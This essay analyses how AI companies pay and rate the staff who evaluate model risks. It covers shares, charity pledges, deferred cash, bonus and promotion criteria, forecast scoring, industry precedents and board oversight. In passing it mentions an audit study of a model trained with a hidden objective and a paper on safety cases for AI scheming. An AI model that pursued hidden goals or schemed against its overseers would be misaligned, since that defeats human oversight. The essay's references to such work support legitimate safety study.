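The schedule costs the company almost nothing, but the employee gives up any later rise in the share price. For an Anthropic employee who sold in 2025, that rise would have been most of her wealth. The company bought back shares that year at a valuation of $61.5 billion, according to The Decoder, and later listed at about $1.5 trillion.

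A plan for selling shares can specify a price as well as a date, so an evaluator could choose a price that the shares will reach only if the next launch goes well. That would tie her more closely to the launch than before. A plan for evaluators should therefore fix the dates and amounts of sales and have the shares sell at the market price.

An evaluator's pay arrangement can stay the same when she moves to another team. The opposite move is harder, because an engineer who becomes an evaluator needs time to sell her shares and can't sell unvested ones at all. At an unlisted company, she may wait years for a buyback. Under Anthropic's 2025 limit of 20%, someone with $3 million in shares could have sold only $600,000 worth.

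### Pledging shares to charity

One Anthropic employee, replying under Carlsmith's post, described a legally binding pledge of half their equity to charity. The company matches such gifts at three dollars to one for relatively early employees, on up to half their equity, and at one to one for later employees, on up to a quarter.

If the evaluator pledges half her shares and doesn't care what the charities receive, her expected loss on the shares falls by half, just as it would if she sold them. But people who give away that much money usually do care. With the three-to-one match, her $1.5 million becomes $6 million for causes she has chosen, and if the company matches in shares, all of it depends on the share price. If she also values a dollar for those causes as much as a dollar of her own, she has $7.5 million at stake instead of $3 million, and objecting to the routine finding costs her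 $71,500. The pledge reduces her conflict only if she values a donated dollar at less than 25 cents of her own money, or less than 50 cents with the one-for-one match on a quarter of her shares.

In the copy of the discussion that accompanies Carlsmith's post, the employee acknowledged that pledged money is still a source of bias, but thought their own pledge added very little to it. Colleagues had pledged far more to similar causes, so the employee thought they would have had 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed even without any shares. The employee also didn't remember considering their equity when arguing for something that would cost the company money. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Both could be right, but if the 99% figure is roughly correct, it is a problem for Scholl's proposal too, because an evaluator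 paid in cash would still want a high share price if her friends had promised billions to causes she cares about.

An employee's pledge to give shares to charity works better if she hands them over immediately to a fund that sells them, because the charities' money then no longer depends on the next launch. If she promises to give them later instead, she can change her mind unless the promise is binding. A binding pledge still applies if she changes jobs, and the company pays the matching donation.

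### Shares that pay only if AI turns out well

A participant in the 2024 discussion suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company or the world produced AI that safely and massively improved people's lives. Suppose the evaluator's $3 million is windfall equity, and that the feared incident would cancel it but a short delay wouldn't affect it. A 2% chance of losing $3 million is an expected loss of $60,000. Her objection has a 30% chance of preventing that loss, so objecting has an expected benefit to her of $18,000, which would reduce the cost of objecting to $31,000. This is the only arrangement here that gives her a substantial financial reason to be careful.

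The condition is hard to write because somebody has to decide, perhaps fifteen years from now, whether AI has turned out well, and the company will want a definition it can meet. Testing whether the company's own AI has improved the world gives the employee a reason to hurry again, because falling behind a competitor could make her award worthless. If the test is how the world as a whole has fared, one model's release will usually make little difference to her chance of being paid.

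Staff would also value an award less if they might never receive it, so a company might have to promise several million dollars in windfall equity to replace $1 million in ordinary shares. It would probably still have to pay them enough cash in the meantime for expenses such as rent. Staff who move to another team or company should keep the award, since otherwise their employer can threaten to take it away.

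Another participant went further, proposing to pay evaluators nothing until somebody proved them right, and then a huge prize. Others replied that this would exclude good people with no other income, and that anyone who works for nothing is probably getting paid in some other way, perhaps by someone with different aims. Proof would also be scarce. An evaluator would go unpaid for her best work if her warning kept a dangerous model from release, because the harm she predicted would never occur.

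### Deferred cash that the company can cancel

Deferred cash avoids most of the guesswork, because its value does not depend on the share price or the future of the world. A company could replace the evaluator's shares with cash, pay most of it at once, and hold back $200,000 for four years, as European banks do with part of a risk-taker's bonus. If the company later found that she had hidden or softened a result, it could cancel the unpaid amount.

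Deferred cash removes the same $9,000 from the $58,000 as ordinary cash does. The threat of cancellation also gives her a small incentive to report honestly. If she softens her report, there is a 2% chance of an incident. Suppose an inquiry would then have an even chance of tracing the softer wording to her. Her expected loss is $2,000. She avoids that loss by objecting, even if the company overrules her, whereas with shares she gains only if she prevents the incident. But $2,000 is little compared with the $40,000 she stands to lose on her promotion, and even a deferred sum ten times as large would leave her worse off for objecting.

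Deferred pay should be cancelled only for specific conduct, such as leaving a failed test out of a report. If any incident can trigger cancellation, evaluators will protect themselves by objecting to everything. If the trigger is as vague as a breach of trust, the company can use it against a critic. Even with a specific trigger, a company could evade the rule by never investigating.

The company can hold the deferred cash at little cost, though the evaluator would want interest. She also has some stake in the company's survival, since it might not pay her if it went bankrupt. Thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, so investors do not treat that risk as zero. Putting the money in a separate trust that creditors can't reach would remove the risk. If she changes role, the company should pay the remaining instalments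 on their original dates, but it should still be able to cancel them for something she did as an evaluator.

The next table compares these arrangements using the invented figures. The launch bonus and the promotion stay as they were, so each total includes the $49,000 they cost her.

| Arrangement | Routine finding, before counting the incident | Routine finding, with a 2% incident risk | Serious finding, with a 2% incident risk |
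|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million in shares | $58,000 | $49,000 | $220,000 |
| Cash, with the old shares sold | $49,000 | $49,000 | $49,000 |
| Half the shares sold on schedule | $53,500 | $49,000 | $134,500 |
| Half pledged with a three-to-one match, gifts valued like her own money | $71,500 | $49,000 | $476,500 |
| Shares that pay only if AI turns out well | $49,000 | $31,000 | $31,000 |
| Cash, with $200,000 deferred and cancellable | $49,000 | $47,000 | $47,000 |

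On these numbers, ordinary cash does nearly as well as deferred cash and is much simpler. Windfall equity does better only because the example assumes somebody has written a condition that works.

### What people lose when they leave

An evaluator who has lost an argument inside the company may want to resign and warn the public. Her exit terms then matter more than the form of her pay. She would forfeit her unvested equity almost anywhere, but at OpenAI until 2024 she could also have lost her vested equity unless she promised not to criticise the company. After Kelsey Piper reported these terms in Vox in May 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in its documents. OpenAI dropped the terms and told former employees that it would not enforce them.

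Such a threat can work even if the company never carries it out. If the evaluator thought there was only a 2% chance of losing her $3 million, her expected loss would be $60,000, more than the total in the $58,000 example. Cash that she has already received is much harder to take back. Deferred cash could be used to make the same threat, unless the contract guarantees that people who leave and criticise the company will still be paid.

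Anthropic, like OpenAI, has restricted what former staff could say. Carlsmith wrote in a footnote to his post that Anthropic used to have secret agreements not to criticise it, but had stopped using them and no longer enforced the old ones. He thought it was bad that they had existed.

Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026 is an example of ordinary forfeiture, in which an employee leaves before their stock vests. He resigned over the dangers of AI after four months as a researcher. By his account, employees have to stay six months before any stock vests, so he kept none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

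His case lends some support to the objection that Greenblatt described. Coxon's warning cost him money because he gave up his shares, which he could not have done if Anthropic had paid him only in cash. But he gave them up by leaving, when he could no longer influence a release from inside. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but that he worried about what pressure to race would lead to later. He also still has a financial interest in the industry, because he owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. A general slowdown in AI would probably hurt the value of that equity, while trouble at Anthropic alone might help it.

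Coxon's vesting schedule gave him a reason to wait, though he didn't. An employee who becomes alarmed in her fourth month can collect her first shares by keeping quiet until her sixth, and the company may have released a dangerous model by then. Vesting in monthly portions from the first day would remove that deadline, though another portion would always be due the next month. A cash bonus for staying a full year would create the same problem as the six-month rule. With an ordinary monthly salary, someone who left after four months would keep four months' pay and have no larger payment to wait for.

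## Writing the criteria for bonuses and promotion

Even if the company pays the evaluator entirely in cash, objecting costs her an expected $9,000 in launch bonus and $40,000 through a lower chance of promotion. Both losses depend on what the company counts as good work. It could judge her by the launches she supports, the releases she blocks, the flaws she finds, the incidents she avoids or her peers' assessment of her reasoning, but she can game any of these measures.

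The general problem is Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The IChemE Safety Centre, which advises hazardous industries, quotes the law in *Culture, Risk and Governance* (2019) and warns that people start managing the measure instead of the system. It adds that employers make this easier because they typically reward results without asking how people achieved them.

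### Launches supported and releases blocked

Launches are easy to count, but an evaluator who is rated on that count can raise it by approving more of them, or by volunteering for small updates that worry nobody and leaving the difficult model to a colleague. A criterion such as "unblocks partner teams" can also reward approving launches, because a manager with a launch next week may well mark her down for requesting three more weeks.

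In the base example, where the employee still owns shares, dropping the launch bonus takes $9,000 off the $58,000 cost of objecting. The $40,000 for the promotion remains, because the promotion panel would still want to see shipped work.

If the company instead paid her $30,000 for every release she stopped, each objection with a 30% chance of success would be worth $9,000 to her, whether or not the model was dangerous. If one of the year's five releases were dangerous, she could expect $9,000 for objecting only to that one and $45,000 for objecting to all five. But if she objected to all five, her colleagues would soon stop believing her, and her chance of stopping the dangerous release would fall below 30%.

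Paying for blocked releases also discourages safety staff from helping early. If a safety employee warns the training team about a weakness in the second month of a project and they fix it that week, she has nothing left to block, so she gets no bonus even though this is the best result for the company.

### Flaws found

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) suggests that testers' pay should depend partly on the flaws they find, with more for bigger flaws, and not directly on the developer's success. It calls getting these incentives right an open problem. Such pay rewards the open-ended searching that a launch bonus crowds out, and the evaluator keeps it even if management overrules her.

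It also gives her a reason to exaggerate. Say the company pays $2,000 for a moderate flaw and $20,000 for a severe one. She finds a flaw she considers moderate but thinks there is a 20% chance a reviewer would accept it as severe. If a rejected claim still earns the moderate rate, calling the flaw severe brings her $5,600 on average instead of $2,000. If a rejected claim earns nothing, calling it severe still brings her $4,000 on average, and the company would have to reject more than nine out of ten such claims for honest reporting to pay better. She can also report one flaw as five by describing each way of triggering it separately.

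Late reporting is harder to spot. A flaw that engineers could fix in an afternoon may look moderate in an early version of the model, but the same flaw looks severe a week before launch, when fixing it would delay the release. Even with a 30% chance that a colleague finds it first or later training removes it, waiting is worth an average of $14,000 to the employee who found it, compared with $2,000 for reporting it now. While she waits, engineers keep building on a faulty version. A yearly limit on payments also encourages delay, since someone who reaches it in November has a reason to save her next discovery for January.

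The company can reduce both problems by writing its severity scale before testing starts and basing it on the harm a flaw could do, regardless of how inconvenient the fix would be. Somebody who gets no share of the payment should also rate each flaw, without seeing the tester's rating. Automatic records of every test run would show when a flaw was first seen, but not whether the tester had suspected it earlier and delayed the test.

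An evaluator whose model is safe could still go unrewarded, because she may search thoroughly and find nothing. The company needs to know that her search was thorough, and one way to check is to plant a flaw in a practice model and see whether she finds it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic did something similar when they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. Planted flaws only test whether evaluators can find the kinds of flaw that somebody thought of planting, but they let a careful evaluator show her skill even when the model she is assigned is safe.

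### Incidents avoided

A careful evaluator and a careless one can both go five years without a serious incident, so a clean record doesn't distinguish them well. Staff can also make their record look better by defining "incident" narrowly, attributing a complaint to user error, or not monitoring closely. If bonuses depend on a clean record, an evaluator who persuades the company to monitor its models better will probably find more incidents and lose her bonus.

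After an explosion at BP's Texas City oil refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, an independent panel found that BP had relied too much on its personal injury rate. Managers could infer very little about the risk of an explosion from a low rate of slips and cuts. According to the IChemE Safety Centre's summary, the panel's recommendations included a combined set of leading and lagging indicators. Lagging indicators count what has already gone wrong, and leading indicators measure the condition of the safeguards beforehand.

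At an AI company, leading indicators might include the share of planned tests that staff completed, the number of known flaws still open after their deadline, and whether the automatic shut-off works in a drill. People can game these as well. The IChemE Safety Centre describes an inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank tracked the actions it had promised to take on risk, but often extended the deadlines without explanation. It did not review whether the actions had worked, and seemed to put more effort into assessing risks than into acting on the results. Companies should therefore report the original deadlines alongside any count of overdue fixes.

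### Reasoning judged by peers

Peer review is the most promising of the five for rare disasters, because reviewers can compare a conclusion with the test results without waiting for a disaster to happen.

Peer review also has weaknesses. Friends can praise each other's reports, and a long, cautious, well-formatted report can look better reasoned than a blunt one-page report that is correct. Reviewers may share the author's assumptions or own shares in the company. Reviewers who know that a release turned out fine may judge a reasonable warning foolish.

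Some of this is preventable. Two reviewers could receive the raw results and write their own conclusions before reading hers. They shouldn't know who wrote the report, how close the launch was or what management decided. In a team of ten people they would often recognise the author anyway, so a company might need reviewers from another department or from outside.

### A bonus for accurate forecasts

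Another approach is to ask the evaluator how likely an incident is and pay her for accuracy. Weather forecasters have scored themselves by the squared error of their forecasts since the 1950s, and a bonus can use the same rule:

bonus = $100,000 × (1 − (p − x)²)

Here p is the probability she forecasts, and x is 1 if the incident happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she forecasts 30%, she receives $51,000 if the incident happens and $91,000 if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is 30%, she can expect $79,000 on average. If she lowers her forecast to 10% to please the product team, she receives $19,000 if the incident happens and $99,000 if it doesn't. Given what she believes, that averages $75,000, which is $4,000 less than she would expect from forecasting honestly.

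Honesty is always best under this rule. If q is the probability she believes, her expected bonus is:

$100,000 × (1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²)

She can't change q(1 − q), which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The last term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p equals q.

But the square of a small number is tiny, so an evaluator who believes the risk is 1% and reports zero loses only $100,000 × 0.01², or $10, on average. In 99 cases out of 100 she earns $10 more by reporting zero, and in the remaining case she earns $1,990 less. Objecting costs her $9,000 in expected launch bonus, and the company would have to offer a maximum bonus of $90 million for the lie to cost her as much on average.

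Other formulas penalise overconfidence more heavily. One pays the evaluator according to the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so a forecast of zero followed by an incident would cost her an infinite amount. The company would therefore need to set a minimum forecast, say 0.1%, and scale the payments so that the worst result pays nothing and the best pays $100,000. An evaluator who believed the risk was 1% and reported 0.1% would then lose about $204 on average, compared with $8 under the squared rule. That still wouldn't stop many people from underreporting the risk a week before a launch.

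A forecast can also prevent the incident it warns about. If she reports 30% and the company holds the model back, no incident happens and she receives $91,000, whereas a report of zero would have paid her $100,000. To avoid punishing her for being persuasive, the company would have to leave the forecast unscored and pay her a fixed sum. She would then have a reason to play down the risk so that the release goes ahead if that sum is too low, or to exaggerate the risk if it is too high.

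Forecast bonuses therefore suit frequent, minor failures. Before each release, the company could ask her twenty questions, such as whether users will get round a certain refusal within thirty days. Five releases a year would give a hundred forecasts, worth up to $1,000 each. If she thought each failure had a 30% chance but reported 10%, she would lose about $4,000 over the year, and about thirty failures would occur where she had predicted ten. Somebody else should choose the questions, because otherwise she could fill the list with ones everyone knows the answer to. Accuracy on these questions may show good habits, but it is weak evidence of her judgement about an engineered disease.

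### A sample set of criteria

No single measure is good enough, but several together can limit each other's faults. These criteria are for the evaluator's annual bonus, $60,000 in the earlier example. Nobody has tested the weights, so they are a starting point for argument.

| Criterion | Weight | What reviewers examine | Protection against gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 35% | Test records, follow-up of odd results, performance on planted flaws | Reviewers do not count flaws |
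| Reasoning | 35% | Whether the conclusions follow from the results, including conclusions that are too harsh | Reviewers do not know the author, launch date or decision |
| Reporting | 20% | Time from first sighting to first notice, and her severity ratings beside independent ones | The company writes the severity scale before testing |
| Forecasts | 10% | Accuracy on frequent, minor failures | Somebody else chooses the questions |

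The document should also list what does not count: launch dates, the number of launches or objections, revenue, whether management took the employee's advice, and whether the product team found her easy to work with. Without that list, a manager can still count any of these as part of "reasoning".

In the invented case, the evaluator would get credit for thinking to split up the dangerous requests and for reporting the result the same day. Her reviewers might prefer "needs further testing" to "should not ship", because her sample was small and no specialist had seen the answers, or they might prefer the harsher wording. Either way, she would do best by writing what she thought the results supported.

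Under these criteria, $42,000 of her bonus still depends on other people's difficult judgements about search and reasoning. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests keeping incentives weak when measurement is this noisy, so a company could reasonably move half the bonus into her salary and apply the criteria to the rest.

### A promotion standard

A promotion panel that wants evidence of impact needs to know what impact looks like when nothing ships. A standard for risk evaluators could read:

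1. Candidates can qualify without having worked on a released model.
2. A documented objection is an achievement if it sets out the evidence, says how sure the candidate was, and names a test or fix that would settle the matter. It counts equally whether management accepted or rejected it.
3. Prevented harm is an achievement if a second person reproduced the flaw and tests before and after the fix show the difference.
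4. Withdrawing an objection because of new evidence counts in the candidate's favour.
5. The panel reads up to three pieces of work in full. It does not add up launches or objections.

The second rule removes the penalty for losing an argument. Without the fifth rule, it would also encourage people to file an objection to everything in case one proved useful later. A panel that reads three objections closely has a better chance of telling careful objections from defensive ones than a panel that counts thirty.

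The third rule addresses the problem Michael Lynch had at Google, where the committee couldn't see what his repairs had achieved. Nobody can prove that a biology flaw would have led to an attack, but the evaluator can show that the model answered nine of sixty split-up requests before the fix and none afterwards, and a colleague can confirm it. Some results will be too dangerous to show the whole panel, so a member with clearance would have to vouch for them.

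If this standard meant that objecting lowered her chance of promotion by two percentage points instead of ten, the expected loss would fall from $40,000 to $8,000. If the company also dropped the launch bonus, the total cost of objecting would fall from $58,000 to $17,000, including $9,000 from her shares. The remaining two points allow for panel members who read the standard and still prefer people who ship products.

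### Microsoft's security weighting

Better criteria for evaluators don't change the incentives of the executives and product leads who can overrule them. Companies have tried tying those people's bonuses to safety too. Microsoft's experience with cybersecurity is the closest recent example, because flaws in its products can hurt many people outside the company.

In 2023, hackers broke into Microsoft's Exchange Online email service. The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in April 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and had not given security investment enough priority, according to VietnamPlus' *Dấu ấn điều hành của CEO Satya Nadella tại Microsoft*. The next month, Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security. In August it made security a core priority in every employee's review. Staff had to discuss with their managers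 what they had done to improve security, and this could affect their bonuses and promotions.

The size of the incentive at the top is public. Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement, the document it sends shareholders before their annual meeting, gives these weights for the cash bonus of its chief executive, Satya Nadella, for the year to June 2025:

| Part of the bonus | Weight | Score (out of 200%) |
|---|---|---|
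| Revenue and operating income | 70% | 117% |
| Security | 10% | 140% |
| Product, customers and stakeholders | 10% | 160% |
| Culture | 10% | 155% |

His target bonus was $7.5 million, three times his salary of $2.5 million. His scores earned him $9.555 million, including $1.05 million for security. His total pay that year was $96.4 million (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*), so a security score of zero would have cost him 11% of his bonus but only about 1% of his total pay. For the other top executives, financial results and individual performance each counted for half of the bonus.

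Most of Nadella's pay was in stock, which GeekWire put at about $84.2 million. Microsoft measures performance for his stock awards by growth in several kinds of revenue and by the return on its shares compared with other large companies. For the last year of an award that ended in June 2025, growth in Xbox revenue had a weight of 15% and security had none. If Microsoft applied those weights to an entire $50 million award, $7.5 million at target would depend on Xbox revenue growth, ten times the $750,000 of his cash bonus that depends on security.

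A cut to the cash bonus can make little difference to the total in such a package. Nadella asked for a cut after the cyberattacks, but his total pay for 2024 still rose by more than 60% (Pringle, 2024). Constantin reports that a 5% fall in Xbox content revenue reduced his cash bonus for the year to June 2026. The bonus was still higher than the year before, at $10.3 million according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*, while his total pay fell by about 6% to $90.6 million.

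The board based the 140% security score on Nadella devoting the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the company's security programme, making measurable progress in all six of its areas, and helping more than 700 rural hospitals. These may all be real achievements, but they mostly describe effort, and shareholders can't tell from them how likely another serious intrusion had become. In July 2025, weeks after the scoring period ended, hackers attacked organisations around the world through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software that an earlier update had only partly fixed. Even a fair score could have missed this risk, because a company can make measurable progress on security while a dangerous flaw remains.

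For ordinary staff, the effect depends on what else their managers reward. Since 2013, Microsoft's reviews have considered employees' own impact, their contribution to colleagues' success and how they build on other people's work, VietnamPlus reports. A reviewer could count delaying a colleague's launch over a security flaw as either helping or hindering that colleague. More recently, the head of Microsoft's Azure cloud division promised to recognise "exceptional impact". Top performers will get bigger stock awards, and employees who fall below expectations will have formal discussions with their managers, according to Business Today's *'Bigger rewards, tougher reviews'*. Security may remain a core priority in Azure's reviews, but staff will also have a larger incentive to do whatever their managers count as "impact".

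### Facebook's social issues and Transocean's safest year

Facebook changed its company-wide bonus in early 2019, after two years of scandals over privacy and election interference. The old formula had rewarded measures such as user growth. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told staff that the part of the bonus tied to company performance would now reflect progress on major social issues, new products, support for businesses and more open communication. Facebook did not give these aims fixed weights, so its directors had to judge the company's performance as a whole.

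The following month, a gunman livestreamed part of his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook. He murdered 51 people. Facebook said it had removed 1.5 million copies of the video within a day. Under the formula, its progress on social issues could have been scored as a terrible failure because of the broadcast or as an impressive response because of the removals. Cutting a company-wide factor also costs the people closest to the problem no more than anyone else with the same bonus. With the new formula, Facebook did at least stop paying everyone explicitly for growth.

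Transocean had the opposite problem, because it measured safety precisely. It owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. Safety made up a quarter of the formula for its executives' cash bonuses, measured by the rate of recordable injuries and a second rate based on how severe incidents could have been. For 2010, executives received about two-thirds of the safety part of their bonus. Transocean told shareholders that by these measures it had achieved "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". After a public outcry, its top executives gave the safety money to a fund for the victims' families.

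An injury rate can hide a disaster because it counts a death the same as a minor injury. Companies usually express the rate as injuries per 200,000 hours of work. If a company's 20,000 workers each work 2,000 hours a year, or 40 million hours in total, eleven deaths add only 0.055 to the rate. If the company also prevents eleven minor injuries, such as cuts that need stitches, the rate doesn't change at all. The corresponding measure for an AI company would be harmful answers per million conversations, which could fall every month even if one answer gave a user real help with a weapon.

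Transocean's 25% weight was larger than Microsoft's 10%, so a bigger weight is not enough. If the score stays high after a catastrophe, raising its weight only increases executives' bonuses. The criteria therefore have to let a severe failure override the score.

For executives and product leads at an AI company, that suggests something like the following:

- Nobody earns a bonus for meeting a launch date while a serious safety finding is open.
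- Anyone who overrules a documented objection writes down why, and those reasons form part of his own review.
- Hiding a finding, or pressing an evaluator to soften one, cancels the year's whole bonus even if no harm follows.
- After a severe incident, the directors reconsider the whole bonus and any unvested stock, including the parts that depend on revenue.

The last rule would have put Nadella's entire $9.555 million bonus at risk instead of $1.05 million, as well as stock worth far more.

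A penalty that large gives executives a strong reason to hide an incident or argue that it wasn't severe, so the directors should be lenient when executives disclose incidents promptly and harsh when they conceal them. The second rule similarly gives executives a reason to prefer spoken concerns, because they must answer for every written objection they overrule. The promotion standard has the opposite effect on evaluators, because an objection helps an evaluator's case for promotion only if she has written it down.

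## Deciding who sets the pay and checking the result

Even well-written criteria won't help the evaluator much if the manager who applies them has promised the product team a launch date. To separate rating safety staff from meeting launch dates, a company has to decide whose pay to protect, who rates those people, where their bonus money comes from, and who can dismiss the head of safety.

### Four steps and their costs

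The company starts by listing the roles it wants to protect. Job titles are a poor guide, so it is better to trace each safety finding in the last three releases from the test to the release decision and list everyone who wrote, edited or reviewed it or could have overruled it. At a company with fifty risk evaluators, the list might also include fifteen managers and committee members.

The list is easy to draw up, but people will argue about who belongs on it. An engineer who tests models one day a week is partly an evaluator, and wherever the company sets the cut-off, some managers will assign the testing to people just below it. People should also stay on the list until they have had one full review after leaving the role. Otherwise a manager can transfer an evaluator who objected, and her new boss can give her a poor review.

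Next, the company has someone who isn't responsible for a launch rate everyone on the list. That person should also handle promotion nominations and layoff rankings, because Boeing's experience suggests that managers can retaliate through any decision the rules don't cover. Product managers can still report facts, such as whether a test report arrived on the agreed day, as long as the evaluator can see and respond to what they wrote.

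This step has the biggest drawbacks. The new rater sees less of her daily work, so the rating may be less accurate. Product teams may also stop inviting her to early meetings once she belongs to another department, and she would then hear about a change to the model's training too late to fix it easily. The company can reduce her isolation by letting her sit and work with the product team while someone outside it rates her. She may grow loyal to that team, so the company might rotate evaluators between products every year or two, though evaluators lose some knowledge of the model with each move.

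The third step is to fund the bonuses separately. An independent rater helps little if the bonus pool shrinks whenever a launch slips. With fifty evaluators and a target bonus of $60,000 each, the pool is $3 million. If the pool depends on the company's results, a fall in the company factor from 1 to 0.95 cuts it by $150,000. The directors could instead fix the pool at the start of the year, preferably for two or three years, because a finance chief who can cut next year's pool after a delayed launch can still put pressure on the team.

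A fixed pool will annoy people in good years and bad ones. If the company factor rises to 1.25, the evaluator's colleagues get $75,000 while she gets $60,000. If it falls to 0.8, they get $48,000 and may resent her $60,000, particularly if they think her objection caused the bad year. A fixed pool also makes evaluators compete for shares, which discourages them from helping each other with difficult tests.

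Finally, the directors approve the pay and dismissal of the head of safety. Banks' compensation committees already oversee the pay of senior risk officers, and professional standards for internal auditors have long called for the board to approve the chief auditor's pay and removal. The chief executive can propose a figure or a dismissal but must give written reasons, and the directors hear from the head of safety in private before they vote.

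Directors meet only a few times a year and get much of their information from the chief executive, so they may approve whatever they are shown. They may also take months to remove a head of safety who is bad at the job. A chief executive who can't dismiss the head of safety can still cut the department's staff or put another executive above it. Directors should therefore also have to approve large cuts to the department's budget and changes to whom it reports.

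### OpenAI's safety teams join research

OpenAI changed such a reporting line in July 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) relays Wired's account of a memo from the chief research officer, Mark Chen. Safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, in a larger role as vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and his interim successor, Saachi Jain, would report to Glaese. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) later listed Heidecke among several departures from the safety and alignment teams, and cited Wired's description of the alignment teams' reorganisation as messy.

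Chen wrote in his memo that the reason was that safety work had become harder to coordinate, because OpenAI was training models faster and "release cycles have come down greatly in turn". He told Wired in a statement that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* also quotes the statement.

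This is a serious argument because it addresses the isolation of a separate department. An evaluator who learns in the second month that a training method makes a model too compliant can get the method changed in days. But the reorganisation also makes one executive responsible for both research progress and the people who may have to delay it. If Glaese is judged more on new models than on safety, that preference can affect the ratings of everyone below her. Her background in alignment may make this less likely, but her successor could have a different background.

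The unsigned newsletter aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, claims that Glaese reports to Chen and that the change moves safety further from the decisions that set the pace of releases. Chen says it does the opposite. Readers can't tell who is right from an organisation chart. They would need to know who rated Heidecke before July, who rates Jain now, and what Glaese's bonus depends on, and OpenAI has published none of this. The Hugging Face attack came within days of Wired's report, so it can't have prompted the reorganisation, and the new structure had hardly any time to contribute to it.

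OpenAI has people outside this reporting line. It still has a separate head of preparedness, according to Engadget. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before outside customers get it. It says the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these judgments and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) doubts that the foundation, the nonprofit meant to oversee the company, has enough staff and access to do so, but acknowledges that much of the relevant information is private.

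Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, wrote to that committee and to the advisory group only after losing their jobs. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the two bodies that staff could no longer tell what was allowed. If the committee had reviewed the dismissals beforehand, it could have compared them with how OpenAI treated other people who broke the same rules. A company could have its directors review the dismissal of anyone on the list of protected roles before it takes effect, though this would slow the response to a genuine leak. Suspending the person on full pay in the meantime would limit the risk.

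### Anthropic's directors and trustees

Anthropic's prospectus describes a safety and risk committee of its board. The committee's members would come from the outside directors, who receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock, so over three-quarters of their pay is in stock. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive a fixed fee.

If a director keeps three years of stock awards and the share price stays level, the shares are worth $975,000. A delay that cuts the price by 1% costs the director $9,750, and a finding that cuts it by 20% costs $195,000, nearly two years' cash fees. The evaluator in the invented example owns three times as many shares, but her objection had only a 30% chance of delaying the launch, so her expected loss on them was $9,000. A director with the deciding vote expects to lose slightly more. Many directors are rich enough not to notice a loss of $9,750,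 but they might notice one of $195,000.

Investors like directors to own stock because it gives them a reason to protect the company's value. That incentive is useful when directors are judging an acquisition, but less useful when most of the harm from a bad decision would fall on people who own no shares. If Anthropic's safety and risk committee had four members, the company could pay them entirely in cash for $1.7 million a year, including $1.3 million to replace their stock. They would still want to keep seats worth $425,000 a year each, so it also matters who can remove them.

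Trustees receive a fixed fee that doesn't move with the share price, so they have the least financial interest in a launch of anyone in the structure. But a trustee who reads every safety report earns the same as one who skims them, and the fee doesn't protect a trustee from losing the post. The bigger limitation is that trustees are the furthest from the launch decision. They only elect the directors, who receive stock and oversee a chief executive whose shares are worth billions. If thezvi's reading of the prospectus is right, founders and employees together can also overrule the trustees.

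Even when a company has a safety and risk committee, a separate compensation committee usually sets executive pay, which can include the safety head's. The directors on the compensation committee may know what other companies pay a head of safety, but not whether their own has done the job well. One solution is for the safety and risk committee to write the performance assessment and for the compensation committee to set the pay based on it, without changing the rating.

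### What the EU Code and the rubric ask for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, includes a general rule about such incentives. In Measure 8.3 of the safety chapter, the EU asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples include "appropriate incentives" and "sufficient independence" for the staff who assess and reduce the most serious risks, so that they don't take excessive risks and can judge their models without bias.

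Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. In their statement with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting call the Code a voluntary tool. Companies use it to show that they are meeting their obligations under the EU's AI Act, but they may choose another way to do so.

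Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act. It can fine a company for failing to assess and reduce serious risks, but not simply for giving an evaluator a launch bonus, because the Act doesn't mention such bonuses. A bad pay arrangement would matter legally only as evidence that the company's risk assessment was inadequate.

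The measure doesn't define appropriate incentives, and it offers them as one example among several signs of a healthy culture, so a company might instead point to staff surveys or its whistleblowing policy. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory's safety framework has to describe how the company allocates responsibility for risk, but the list of required contents doesn't include pay. The drafters expected only 5 to 15 developers to fall under these rules, so the Commission's AI Office could reasonably ask each one how it pays its evaluators.

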